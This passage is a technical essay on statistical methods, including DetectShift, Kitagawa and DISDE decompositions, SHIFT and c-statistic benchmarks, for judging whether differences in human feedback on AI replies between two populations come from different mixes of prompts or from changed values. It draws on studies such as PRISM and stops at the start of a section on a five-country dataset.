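Finding DIF doesn't show what caused it. *Validation and investigation of cross cultural equivalence of the Fremantle back awareness* reports DIF in one question between the English and German versions of a questionnaire on back pain. It notes that a bad translation could produce this result, but so could chance, differences in age, sex or illness, a different way of giving the questionnaire, or real cultural differences.

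If the new population judges translated messages, the two groups aren't judging quite the same items. A developer can have bilingual raters judge both versions, some starting with the original and some with the translation. If they call a message harmful in one language and acceptable in the other, the wording probably accounts for at least part of the difference between the populations.

Different instructions can cause a similar mistake. Suppose the old raters had to flag "anything offensive" and the new ones have to flag "anything likely to cause harm". The new raters will probably flag fewer messages even if they hold the same values. Both groups should get the same instructions, examples and answer options, with the messages in random order. If the company has already introduced new instructions, some old raters should use them too.

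The raters' working conditions may matter as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under sustained stress may come to prefer different replies, for example ones that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of the judgements come from such conditions, and the conditions change the probability of preferring a reply by δ, the observed probability is

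p₀ + fδ,

where p₀ is the probability without the stress. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points. Recruiting more people under the same conditions won't remove it. Shared conditions also make the result less precise. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, they count as only 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that this is a hypothesis. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, with little direct evidence from people who rank replies. But the developer can easily check for it by repeating some messages early and late in a session, recording when each rater gave each verdict, and having both groups work during the same weeks. If the new raters' verdicts drift over a session, or change suddenly when the company updates its instructions, a single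 comparison of averages will be misleading.

### When the populations have judged different items

If the old raters are no longer available, the developer has two sets of labelled items that don't overlap. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) offer a method for this case, DetectShift, in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*. It separately tests whether the two populations share each of five distributions: P(x, y), P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x).

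DetectShift measures each difference by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(target probability / source probability) over the target population. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The divergences satisfy

KL(x, y) = KL(y|x) + KL(x) = KL(x|y) + KL(y).

Here x is the flag from the harm classifier. Under prior shift, KL(x, y) and KL(y) are both 0.105, so KL(x|y) is zero. KL(x) is 0.048, which leaves about 0.056 for KL(y|x), compared with 0.049 in the changed-values account. In this example, P(y|x) therefore changes slightly more when everybody's values stay the same than when they change. KL(x|y) separates the two cases, because it is zero under prior shift and 0.097 under changed values.

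The table shows which distributions differ under each kind of shift:

| | x and y together | x | y | x given y | y given x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | Differ | Differs | Differs | Same | Differs |
| Covariate shift | Differ | Differs | Usually differs | Differs | Same |
| Changed values, same items | Differ | Same | Usually differs | Differs | Differs |
| Changed values and different items | Differ | Differs | Usually differs | Usually differs | Differs |

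A developer who tests only "P(y|x) is unchanged" will reject it in three of the four rows, including prior shift, so both P(y|x) and P(x|y) need a test. Prior shift can leave P(y|x) unchanged, though, for example when items fully determine their verdicts. Tenzer and colleagues point out that if P(x|y) and P(y) are both unchanged, P(x) must be too. So if the tests reject only "P(x) is unchanged", either that rejection is a false alarm or another test has missed a difference.

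Even the full pattern isn't enough to show that values have changed if x leaves out something the raters saw. When x is just the flag, the community of affectionate insulters produces exactly the same five numbers as a community whose values have changed. The only way to tell the two apart is to have old raters judge the new messages.

#### How DetectShift works

1. Pool the labelled items from both populations, tag each one with its population, and split them at random into a training set and a test set.
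2. On the training set, train classifiers to guess an item's population from x and y together, from x alone, and from y alone.
3. Turn each guess into a density ratio, which is the odds that the item came from the target times the number of source items divided by the number of target items. With equal numbers, a guess of 67% gives a ratio of 2, meaning that such items are twice as common in the target.
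4. Average the logarithms of these ratios over the target items in the test set. This estimates KL(x, y), KL(x) and KL(y), and subtraction gives KL(y|x) and KL(x|y).
5. Repeat the calculation on artificial datasets in which the hypothesis is true. The p-value is roughly the share of these that give at least as large a divergence as the real data.

The procedure builds its artificial datasets differently for each type of hypothesis. For P(x, y), P(x) and P(y), it shuffles the population tags. For P(x|y), it shuffles them only among items with the same verdict, which preserves any difference in the class proportions. For P(y|x), it keeps the target items and replaces their verdicts with random draws from a model of P(y|x) fitted to the training data from both populations.

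If the developer sets the level at 5%, the shuffling tests wrongly reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time. The guarantee is weaker for P(y|x), where the limit is 5% plus the total variation distance between the model's joint distribution of the target verdicts and the true one. This distance grows with the number of verdicts. If the model's probabilities are all 49% when they should be 50%, the limit is about 13% with 100 target items in the test set and about 30% with 1,000. An apparent change in values may therefore be an error in the model.

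Maia Polo and colleagues first tried DetectShift on simulated data with 2,500 items per sample. It rejected true hypotheses about 5% of the time and nearly always detected large shifts. They then changed only the class proportions in two image datasets and a set of Amazon food reviews. DetectShift rejected every hypothesis except "P(x|y) is unchanged", as it should under prior shift. The other tests they tried missed the change in P(y|x), which must have occurred by Bayes' rule.

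They also applied it to Brazilian credit records. From early 2020, when the pandemic began, changes in how often people paid late, both overall and for a given credit history, made up a larger share of the total shift. They suspect that banks' relief measures caused this. But this analysis used 20,000 records a month, and the experiment with images and reviews used 30,000 items per dataset, far more than most developers will get from a new population. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that developers with few labels first train a classifier on plentiful unlabelled items to guess the population from x alone. The developer then uses the classifier's output in place of x when adding the verdicts.

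*Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) describes another way to test P(y|x) when the items differ. The test keeps each verdict with its item and redraws the population tags, so that items typical of the target usually keep their target tag. This avoids fitting a model of the verdicts, but it requires knowing how likely each kind of item is to come from each population.

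#### Items that only one population brings

None of these tests can compare verdicts on a kind of item that the source population never produced. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measures of concept shift are undefined in that case, because any value of P_source(y|x) for the missing items fits the source data equally well. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which compares real consumers with language models that imitate them, also requires checking for overlap before measuring how differently the two respond.

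Chen and Xia match each target item with similar source items, then measure how much the labels differ within the matched pairs. They find the matches using optimal transport, which moves one set of points onto another with the least total distance. In one experiment, they trained a model on 60 families of enzymes and used it to predict the heat stability of 120 other families. By their estimates, the model's failures were largely due to concept shift.

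For human verdicts, the estimate of concept shift will usually be too high. Suppose half of each population calls a certain message harmful. Two verdicts, one drawn at random from each population, will differ half the time, so the method will report concept shift where none exists. Chen and Xia prove an upper bound on this error, but the bound is large when people often disagree. The matching also depends on how similarity is measured. A measure that uses only the text may pair a real threat with a joke in the same words.

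### Checking a judge's error rates in the new population

A developer who corrects a classifier or language-model judge with error rates from the source population also needs to know whether those rates still hold. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends calculating

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

for each condition and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It is also the number by which the Rogan-Gladen formula divides.

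Fiedler's study compared two language models, not two groups of users. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions with known answers, and two larger models judged whether their answers were correct. The table gives the biology results, with accuracy differences calculated as Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5.

| | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
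| J on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Difference in raw scores | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| After one shared correction | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| After a separate correction for each model | −0.002 | −0.066 |

Gemma 3 was slightly better, but the shared correction made it look much worse, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. With shared error rates, the formula divides the raw difference by one value of J, so it can't change the sign. The raw difference already had the wrong sign because the judges were much less reliable on Gemma 3's answers. Separate corrections avoided the false confidence, but their intervals were too wide to be useful (−0.635 to +0.528 with Mistral Large as judge).

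In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still gave −0.089 and −0.057, again with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler concludes that a difference in J near zero is necessary for sharing a correction but doesn't make sharing one safe.

The same applies to the harm classifier, whose J in the source population is 0.70. J stays at 0.70 under prior shift and falls to about 0.53 under changed values. Under covariate shift it is 0.71, because sensitivity rises from 80% to 89% while specificity falls from 90% to 82%. A developer who looked only at J would reuse the old error rates and estimate that 40% of messages are harmful, when the true figure is 28.6%. Developers therefore need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, ideally within each situation if there are enough labels.

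This check needs more labels than the check on 100 flagged messages. With verdicts on 200 randomly chosen target messages and the earlier 1,000 labelled source messages, the fall in J when values have changed is only about two standard errors. A fall in J doesn't show that values have changed, because harder cases in the new population can also make a judge worse.

### Non-significant results

If a test finds no significant difference, the populations may have the same values, or the test may have been too weak to detect a difference. In the paired example, 12% of messages were in dispute. At that rate, a test on 100 messages would detect a real difference of five percentage points less than a third of the time.

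To show that any difference is small, the developer has to choose a tolerance in advance and try to reject the hypothesis that the difference is at least that large. With a tolerance of five points, the populations count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. If the true difference is zero and 12% of messages are in dispute, about 410 messages give an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

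*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) also uses a tolerance, but in the other direction. It draws random verdicts from a model's probabilities, trains a second classifier to distinguish them from the real verdicts, and tests whether the two sets differ by less than the tolerance. A developer could use this to test a model of the source verdicts on items that the new population has labelled. A rejection would show that the model is off by more than the tolerance, but a non-rejection wouldn't show that it is within the tolerance.

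A test of overall equivalence can also miss differences that cancel across situations. For example, the new raters might call replies harmful 15 percentage points more often in moral disputes and 15 points less often in medical conversations. The tolerance therefore has to hold within each situation, so with four situations the developer needs about 1,640 messages instead of 410.

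## Measuring how much of the gap each shift explains

With enough labels, tests on two real populations will usually detect differences in both the proportions and the verdicts. A developer deciding whether to reweight old judgements or pay for new ones needs to know how much of the gap each difference explains.

Suppose two populations use the same chatbot. In population A, 80% of cases are factual and 20% are value-laden, and people approve 90% of the replies to factual cases and 50% of the replies to value-laden ones. In population B, half the cases are factual and half are value-laden, and people approve 90% and 30% of the replies, respectively. Overall approval is 82% in A and 60% in B, a gap of 22 percentage points.

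### The demographers' method

A country can have a high death rate because its people are old or because people of any given age die more often. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for dividing such a difference into its parts. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give its formulas and its history. The idea is to swap one ingredient at a time:

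| Overall approval | A's approval rates | B's approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| A's mix of cases | 82% | 78% |
| B's mix of cases | 70% | 60% |

Only the 82% and the 60% describe real populations. If the proportions change first, the figure falls from 82% to 70% and then to 60%, so proportions account for 12 points and values for 10. If the values change first, it falls from 82% to 78% and then to 60%, so values account for 4 points and proportions for 18.

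The two answers differ because of an interaction:

(50% − 20%) × (50% − 30%) = 6 percentage points.

Out of every 100 cases, B has 30 more value-laden ones than A, and B's approval rate for replies to value-laden cases is 20 percentage points lower. Together, these differences produce six lost approvals (30 × 0.20) that would not have occurred if only the cases or only the values had changed. If the cases and values are swapped one at a time, all six are attributed to whichever is swapped second.

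Kitagawa offered a three-part version, which reports the interaction separately (12 for proportions, 4 for values and 6 for both together), and a two-part version, which splits it evenly by using averages:

proportions = sum over situations of (average approval rate) × (difference in share)

values = sum over situations of (average share) × (difference in approval rate)

In the example, the first sum is 0.90 × 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.30 = 15 points. The second is 0.65 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 7 points.

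The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* favours leaving out the interaction because the results are easier to interpret. With more than two factors, the usual solution is to average over every order in which the factors can be changed. *Trends, decomposition, and projections of gout burden among middle-aged adults in China* does this for population size, age structure and the rate of gout at each age. Feedback data also have three factors if the developer separates the situations, the prompts and replies within them, and the verdicts, so there are six orders to average.

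The even split is only a convention, and for some decisions one of the original figures is better. For example, the developer may want to know how much approval in B would rise if its people adopted A's standards. The answer is 10 points, because B's cases are the ones the chatbot will receive. The 4-point figure is how far approval in A would fall if its people adopted B's standards. The average of 7 doesn't predict the result of either change.

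The label "values" is also too narrow for the second part, which contains everything that differs within a situation. If B's value-laden prompts are about euthanasia and A's are about parking spaces, the difference in topic counts towards the 7 points. With 200 verdicts from each population, the 7 points also have a standard error of about 4, so the data would be compatible with no change in values. With 1,000 from each, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 11.

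In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who didn't know of Kitagawa's paper, each published a version of the method based on regression. They wanted to know how much of a wage gap came from differences in characteristics such as education, and how much from differences in what people were paid for those characteristics. A developer could use their method on star ratings by fitting one regression per population, with the situation, the language and the reply's length as predictors. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that this method and Kitagawa's are identical when the outcome is yes or no, the predictors are categories, and the regression is ordinary least squares. Kitagawa's formula needs only the shares and the rates, so two companies could compare their users without exchanging conversations.

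A variable can predict verdicts very well even if its proportions explain none of the gap. In the Census Bureau's example, race may strongly predict whether somebody is poor, while a change in racial composition explains little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Likewise, if 20% of the cases from both A and B were value-laden, the proportions would contribute nothing to the gap, however contentious those cases were.

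### DISDE

Kitagawa's table needs enough verdicts in every cell. Whole prompts and replies hardly ever repeat, so a table with one row per item would be almost empty. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) solves this with distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), a method that uses a classifier instead of a table.

Let R_source(x) be the average loss on item x when the source population supplies the verdicts, and R_target(x) the same for the target population. The loss can be any error that developers average over items, such as 1 when the model disagrees with a person and 0 when it agrees. The two functions can be compared only on items that both populations bring, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution, which gives most weight to items that are common in both:

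P_shared(x) ∝ P_source(x) P_target(x) / [P_source(x) + P_target(x)].

The rise in average loss is then the sum of three terms:

1. (average of R_source over shared items) − (average of R_source over source items)
2. (average of R_target over shared items) − (average of R_source over shared items)
3. (average of R_target over target items) − (average of R_target over shared items)

The intermediate averages cancel, so the terms add up to the whole gap. For the chatbot, with the situation as x and approval in place of loss, 32% of shared cases are value-laden, and the steps are as follows:

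| Cases | Verdicts | Approval | Drop | What a large drop suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | A's | 82.0% | | |
| Shared | A's | 77.3% | 4.7 | B brings more of the hard cases that A also brought. Reweight the old data. |
| Shared | B's | 71.0% | 6.3 | People judge the same cases differently. Collect new verdicts or look for a missing variable. |
| B's | B's | 60.0% | 11.0 | The model does badly on cases that were rare in A. Collect more of them. |

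The 6.3 points for values fit the earlier figures. Approval of replies to value-laden cases fell by 20 points, so the values part is 20 points times the share of such cases in whatever mix the developer chooses. A's mix gives 4 points, B's gives 10, the average of the two gives 7 and the shared distribution gives 6.3. Another definition, which makes the shared distribution proportional to the smaller of the two probabilities, would give 5.7. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions weren't very sensitive to the choice of definition.

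#### The classifier that supplies the weights

Nobody can sample from the shared distribution directly, so DISDE reweights real items to approximate it. As in DetectShift, a classifier estimates the probability that each item came from each population. With samples of equal size, each item's weight is proportional to the probability that it came from the other population. In the example, the classifier would give a factual case a 38% chance of coming from B and a value-laden case a 71% chance. Weighting A's cases by these probabilities raises the value-laden share from 20% to 32%, and weighting B's cases by their probabilities of coming from A lowers it from 50% to 32%.

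If a fraction α of the pooled items comes from the target and the classifier gives an item a probability π of belonging there, the weights are proportional to

π / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)] for source items, and

(1 − π) / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)] for target items.

The weighted averages require some verdicts from both populations, though the classifier requires none. Cai and colleagues have in mind a developer with enough target labels to evaluate a model but too few to train one. They recommend computing confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data.

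#### What it found about employment

Their main example is a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. They trained it on people in West Virginia, where it was right 70% of the time, and used it in Maryland, where it was right 61% of the time. DISDE attributed the drop as follows:

| Term | Percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| More of West Virginia's hard cases | 0.78 | 0.66 |
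| Different link between features and employment | 6.29 | 0.97 |
| Cases rare in West Virginia | 1.35 | 0.68 |

About three quarters of the drop came from a change in the link. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the features. Education affects employment, and Marylanders tend to have more of it. When the researchers added education and refitted the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. A developer who didn't know education was missing could easily conclude that similar people behave differently in the two states. A large middle term in a comparison of raters could also come from missing information, such as the earlier part of each conversation.

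In two other experiments, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. In the first, it contained only people in that age group, and the three terms were 0.23, −0.01 and 17.21 points. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. In the second, it also included some older people, and the terms were 2.03, 0.27 and 5.15 points. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, even though the third term was the largest and a large third term is supposed to be a reason to collect new data. The division between the first and third terms, which Cai and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary, is therefore a weak guide to the remedy.

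### The choice of conditioning variable

DISDE also works with another variable z in place of x, such as the situation, the verdict or a model's internal representation of the text. The middle term then measures how much the loss changes among items with the same z. The choice of z can completely change how much of the gap each shift explains.

Suppose A and B each contain lenient raters, who approve 70% of replies to value-laden cases, and strict ones, who approve 20%. Both types approve 90% of replies to factual cases. If 60% of A's raters and 20% of B's are lenient, whatever cases they bring, the approval rates for value-laden cases are 50% and 30%, exactly as before. Kitagawa's averaged formula gives:

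| Conditioning variable | Points from proportions | Points from a changed link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Situation | 15 | 7 |
| Situation and rater type | 22 | 0 |
| Verdict | 22 | 0 |

All four rows describe the same two populations. When we account for both the situation and the rater type, the apparent change in values disappears, because each type judges as before and only the shares of each type differ. The last row is true but useless here, since people in any population approve 100% of the replies they approve.

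Conditioning on the verdict makes more sense when the measure is a model's agreement with people. The harm classifier agreed with the source raters on 88% of messages. Under prior shift, agreement fell to 86%, and conditioning on the verdict attributes all 2 points to the change in proportions. In the changed-values account, agreement fell to 74%, and the same method attributes all 14 points to the change in the link, because the share of harmful messages was 20% in both populations.

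A model's internal representation is riskier to use. Cai and colleagues compared two classifiers of land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One was trained normally, and the other with DANN, a method that makes the representation look the same in old and new images. Their accuracy fell by similar amounts, 7.4 and 7.0 points. For the ordinary model, DISDE attributed practically all of the loss to changes in the representation's distribution. For DANN, it attributed 5.3 of the 7.0 points to a changed link between representation and label. DANN had made the inputs look alike without making the labels easier to predict. A reward model's representation could behave in the same way, so a large middle term might result from how the model was trained rather than from a difference between the people.

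Anyone who reports "7 points from changed values" should therefore say which variable they conditioned on. For feedback, the situation is a reasonable first choice if labellers assign it from the prompt alone. The developer can then check whether the 7 points shrink after also conditioning on the rater's type or anything else the raters knew.

### Items that only one population brings

DISDE's middle term covers only shared items, and Cai and colleagues say the decomposition isn't valid if there are none. Partial overlap is harder to notice. In the experiment with nobody over 25 in the training data, the −0.01 attributed to a changed link came entirely from young people, so it isn't evidence about whether the link differs for older people, who made up much of the target population.

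Suppose a fifth of B's cases concern a local custom that nobody in A ever asked about, and B's people approve 20% of the replies about it. The other cases are half factual and half value-laden, with the same approval rates as before. B's overall approval is now 52%, so the gap is 30 points. How much of the gap comes from changed values depends on how A's people would have judged the replies about the custom, which A's data don't show. At B's mix of cases, changed values account for 4 points if A's people would have rejected all of those replies and 24 points if they would have approved them all.

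DISDE would still give three numbers. It would put the new cases in the third term, which looks like a change in proportions but uses B's verdicts, so any difference in values about the custom would be hidden there. The only direct way to find out whether values differ is to ask some of A's people to judge those replies. Chen and Xia's matching method doesn't need those verdicts, but it gives only an upper limit on the target error. That limit is the sum of the source error, a term for how far the items have moved, and a term for how much verdicts differ within the matches. Because these terms add up to a limit, they are not shares of the actual gap.

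Finer descriptions of the items make the problem worse. A classifier given the full text may identify the population from spelling or place names nearly every time. Almost no items then look shared, and the middle term depends on a few atypical messages. Describing each item by its situation and a few relevant features preserves more overlap but omits more of what the raters saw.

Before dividing the gap, a developer can check how different the two samples are. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) does this for medical prediction models with a "membership model", which predicts from a patient's characteristics and outcome which sample the patient belongs to. The paper measures the membership model's success by the c-statistic, the chance that it ranks a random member of one sample above a random member of the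 other. A value of 0.5 means that the model does no better than chance. For a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg, the c-statistics for three validation samples were 0.56, 0.71 and 0.68. The first sample was so similar to the original that it tested little more than whether the results could be reproduced.

### Finding the subgroups behind a loss

If a model gets worse in some situations and better in others, the changes can cancel out, and a method that splits the average gap will miss them. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called SHIFT that looks for the people or cases that account for a drop in performance.

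The developer first chooses the smallest subgroup that matters, for example 5% of each population, and the largest acceptable drop in performance, called the tolerance. The first stage tests whether any subgroup of at least that size has a larger drop because of a change in inputs or a change in outcomes. To search for changed outcomes, SHIFT uses half of the data to estimate the expected loss on each kind of item in each population, and marks the items where the estimated difference exceeds the tolerance. It then uses the other half to test whether performance on the marked items does drop by more than the tolerance, because using the same data for both steps would make chance differences look real.

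If the first stage finds something, the second stage tests whether a change involving only a few variables could explain it. When outcomes have changed, it checks whether the new verdict depends only on those variables and on the probability of the verdict in the source population. A variable counts as a possible explanation if the test fails to reject it, so with little data almost any variable can pass. Singh and colleagues leave the final judgement to a human expert.

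They tried SHIFT on a model from Nebraska that predicts public health insurance coverage. Its accuracy dropped by 13.7 points in Louisiana. With SHIFT, they found harm from both kinds of change, including a subgroup with about half of the Louisiana data where accuracy fell by 19.4 points. Demographic variables could explain both. They then compared retraining for everybody with an update limited to that subgroup and those variables, scoring each model by its AUC (the same as the c-statistic for a yes-or-no outcome). The original model scored 69.2 out of 100, full retraining 73.0 and the targeted update 74.8. The intervals for the two updates overlap, so the targeted one may not be better overall. In a subgroup that full retraining harmed, full retraining scored 41.8 and the targeted update 66.4, but the researchers picked that subgroup because full retraining did badly there.

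In another case, a model that predicts hospital readmissions lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits as the most likely source of both kinds of change, but the two hospitals' data systems extracted this number differently. After the researchers corrected it, the test for a harmful change in inputs was no longer significant. A developer who finds that one situation explains the whole gap should check that the same labellers, or the same software, assigned the situations in both populations.

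Singh and colleagues designed SHIFT to work with fairly small datasets, and the Nebraska data contained only 3,166 records. But it can miss real changes. In a simulation with 8,000 items per population, where outcomes changed in only one subgroup, SHIFT detected the change 56% of the time, while the better of two rival tests detected it 26% of the time. SHIFT is mainly for tables of named variables, but its first stage also detected accuracy drops in a collection of online comments that people had judged toxic or not, using only numerical representations of the text. For text, the second stage would need someone to define concepts such as topic or dialect beforehand.

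### Separating case mix from wrong coefficients

DISDE can only split a performance measure that averages a loss over single items. The c-statistic doesn't qualify because it compares items with one another, so it depends on how varied they are, which medical researchers call case mix. Telling a death threat from a recipe is easy, but any model will look worse on a population whose messages are all borderline. Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values to separate the effect of case mix from that of incorrect coefficients, the weights a model gives its predictors.

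Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, explain two of them:

- The model-based c-statistic is the value to expect in the new population if the model's probabilities are right. Researchers apply the model to the new patients, draw artificial outcomes from its probabilities at least 100 times per patient, and calculate the c-statistic on those.
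- The refitted c-statistic is the value after researchers re-estimate the coefficients on the new population's real outcomes. It is roughly the best that the same predictors can do there.

The difference between the original c-statistic and the model-based one reflects case mix. If the actual c-statistic in the new population is below the model-based one, the model fits that population poorly, and the c-statistic after refitting shows how much new coefficients could help.

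In one of Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, the c-statistic was 0.92 in both populations even though the predictor had a weaker effect in the new one. The new patients were more varied and so easier to tell apart, which raised the model-based value to 0.96 and offset the weaker effect. In another simulation, the c-statistic fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the model-based value was also 0.88 with large samples, so case mix explained the whole drop. A test that compared only the overall c-statistics rejected the hypothesis that the populations were alike in at most 3% of samples in the first simulation and in up to 39% in the second, so it would have led researchers to worry about the second model instead of the first.

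The same thing happened with real patients. Nieboer and colleagues took a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury and applied it to 14 other studies. Its original c-statistic was 0.71. In one study the c-statistic was 0.69, only 0.02 lower, but the more varied patients should have raised it to 0.77. Refitting the model raised it to 0.73, so new coefficients could recover about half of the shortfall. The rest remained because the predictors were less informative in that study.

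A pairwise reward model allows a similar check. If its probabilities are right, it should agree with people on 73% of pairs where one reply scores one point higher and on 88% where the difference is two points. If the source population has equally many of each, expected agreement is 81%. If only a fifth of the new population's pairs differ by two points, it falls to 76%. When actual agreement there is 70%, closer pairs explain about 5 of the 11 percentage points lost, and about 6 remain. Calculating the 76% requires no new verdicts, but the model must have been calibrated on the source population. If it was overconfident, the 76% would be too high and the remainder would look larger than it is.

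Some of the remaining 6 points may come from pairs on which the old raters would have disagreed with the model just as often. A developer can estimate this part by reweighting the old raters' verdicts to match the new mix of pairs, as DISDE does. In *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose a similar standardisation for measures such as the c-statistic.

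## What studies of user groups have found

Researchers who compare groups of chatbot users have mostly asked whether the groups differ, not whether the difference comes from the mix of items they judged or from their values. Some of their results still help answer the second question, depending on the study's design. If two groups judged the same replies to the same prompts, the mix of items can't explain a difference between their verdicts. The mix could explain it if each group wrote its own prompts, and decomposition methods such as Kitagawa's or DISDE can then separate the two explanations only where the prompts overlap.

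### PRISM, where people rate their own conversations

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. Most then held about six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening prompt. The participant rated each answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

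Kirk and colleagues used clustering software to sort 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics. For each topic, they fitted a regression that predicts whether a conversation is about it from the type of conversation and the person's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth. Of the coefficients for identity, 11% were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

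So groups bring different proportions of situations. The other 89% of coefficients don't show that groups are otherwise alike, because several topics made up less than 2% of the prompts, and small differences in rare topics are hard to detect.

The instructions also influenced the topics. Conversation type was significantly related to every topic except climate change, and two thirds of the conversations were about values or controversies because the researchers asked for them. PRISM's topic proportions are therefore not a reliable estimate of what people ask a chatbot without instructions.

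#### How far the prompts overlap

Kirk and colleagues grouped opening prompts with very similar numerical representations to find people who had asked nearly the same thing. They found 273 groups averaging 3.8 prompts each, so about one prompt in eight had a close match from somebody else. In 84% of these groups, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as varied in gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region as a random group of the same size would be. Many of the largest groups were about issues such as abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and included people from several countries.

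The exceptions, predictably, concern national issues. Mostly White Americans asked about American gun laws, White people in the UK asked about Brexit and Scottish independence, and Australians and New Zealanders asked about treaties with indigenous peoples. PRISM contains few or no verdicts from other groups on those items, so it can't show whether other people would have judged the replies differently. Seven in eight prompts have no close match, so decomposing a gap in PRISM requires describing the prompts by topic or type, which leaves differences within a topic uncontrolled.

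#### Rankings that change with topic and region

Kirk and colleagues also ranked the 21 models by how often each one's answers beat the others'. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did very well in conversations about controversies but not in the unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. The rankings also varied by region. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among people in Africa than it did overall, while Llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the US.

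Kirk and colleagues warn that a model's rank depends on what people ask it as well as on what they like, so the regional changes may not reflect differences in values. In their example, men ask more questions about aliens and GPT-4 answers them poorly, so men would rate GPT-4 lower even if everyone had the same taste in answers. They reduced this problem by using only participants with equal numbers of each type of conversation, but people can still raise different topics within a type. Some of the changes may also be noise, since the top ten models came out almost level in random samples of 100 people.

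A finer check compares men's and women's average scores for the same model on the same topic. PRISM has about 30,000 ratings of opening answers, and roughly 70% of them belong to a topic. Across 22 topics and 21 models, that averages about 45 ratings per combination for men and women together. Kirk and colleagues advise caution here too, because many combinations include only a few people.

A comparison of PRISM with Chatbot Arena has the same difficulty. Among the 14 models in both datasets, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr-7b did better. The prompts may explain this, since PRISM has more controversial topics and Chatbot Arena has more coding tasks. But the two datasets also come from different people with different incentives, and the data don't separate these explanations.

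In a third analysis, small groups of participants chose one model for everybody. When the group was 100 American men, people who weren't men tended to get a model they rated lower than the one 100 representative Americans would have chosen. The men might have had different preferences about the same conversations, or they might have had different conversations and chosen a model that was good at those. Kirk and colleagues say this experiment alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

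#### Disagreement about identical replies

In 40 cases, two or more people happened to rate the same reply to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores differed by 35.4 points on average. When one model answered "Does God exist?" with "yes", three people gave it 71, 17 and 17. In 44 cases where one person rated identical replies, the scores differed by only 5.8 points on average.

People disagree a great deal even when they rate the same item, but it isn't clear how much of this disagreement reflects their values. Three people scored the same polite greeting 1, 24 and 100, and they presumably don't have deep moral differences about greetings. If all the raters in these 40 cases had set the slider at random, the average gap would have been about 42 points, not much more than the real one. Kirk and colleagues point out that someone who always gives low scores may use the slider harshly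 or may belong to a community that all the models serve badly, and that the PRISM data aren't enough to tell which.

The 5.8-point figure probably overstates how consistent people are, because the identical replies usually appeared in the same turn, where people could copy their earlier score. They couldn't do that if they saw the same reply again a week later.

The bigger limitation for comparing populations is that these differences are between individuals. Separating disagreement between groups, such as religious and non-religious people, from disagreement within them requires at least two raters from each group, and 26 of the 40 cases have only two raters in total.

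### Community Alignment, where five countries judge the same replies

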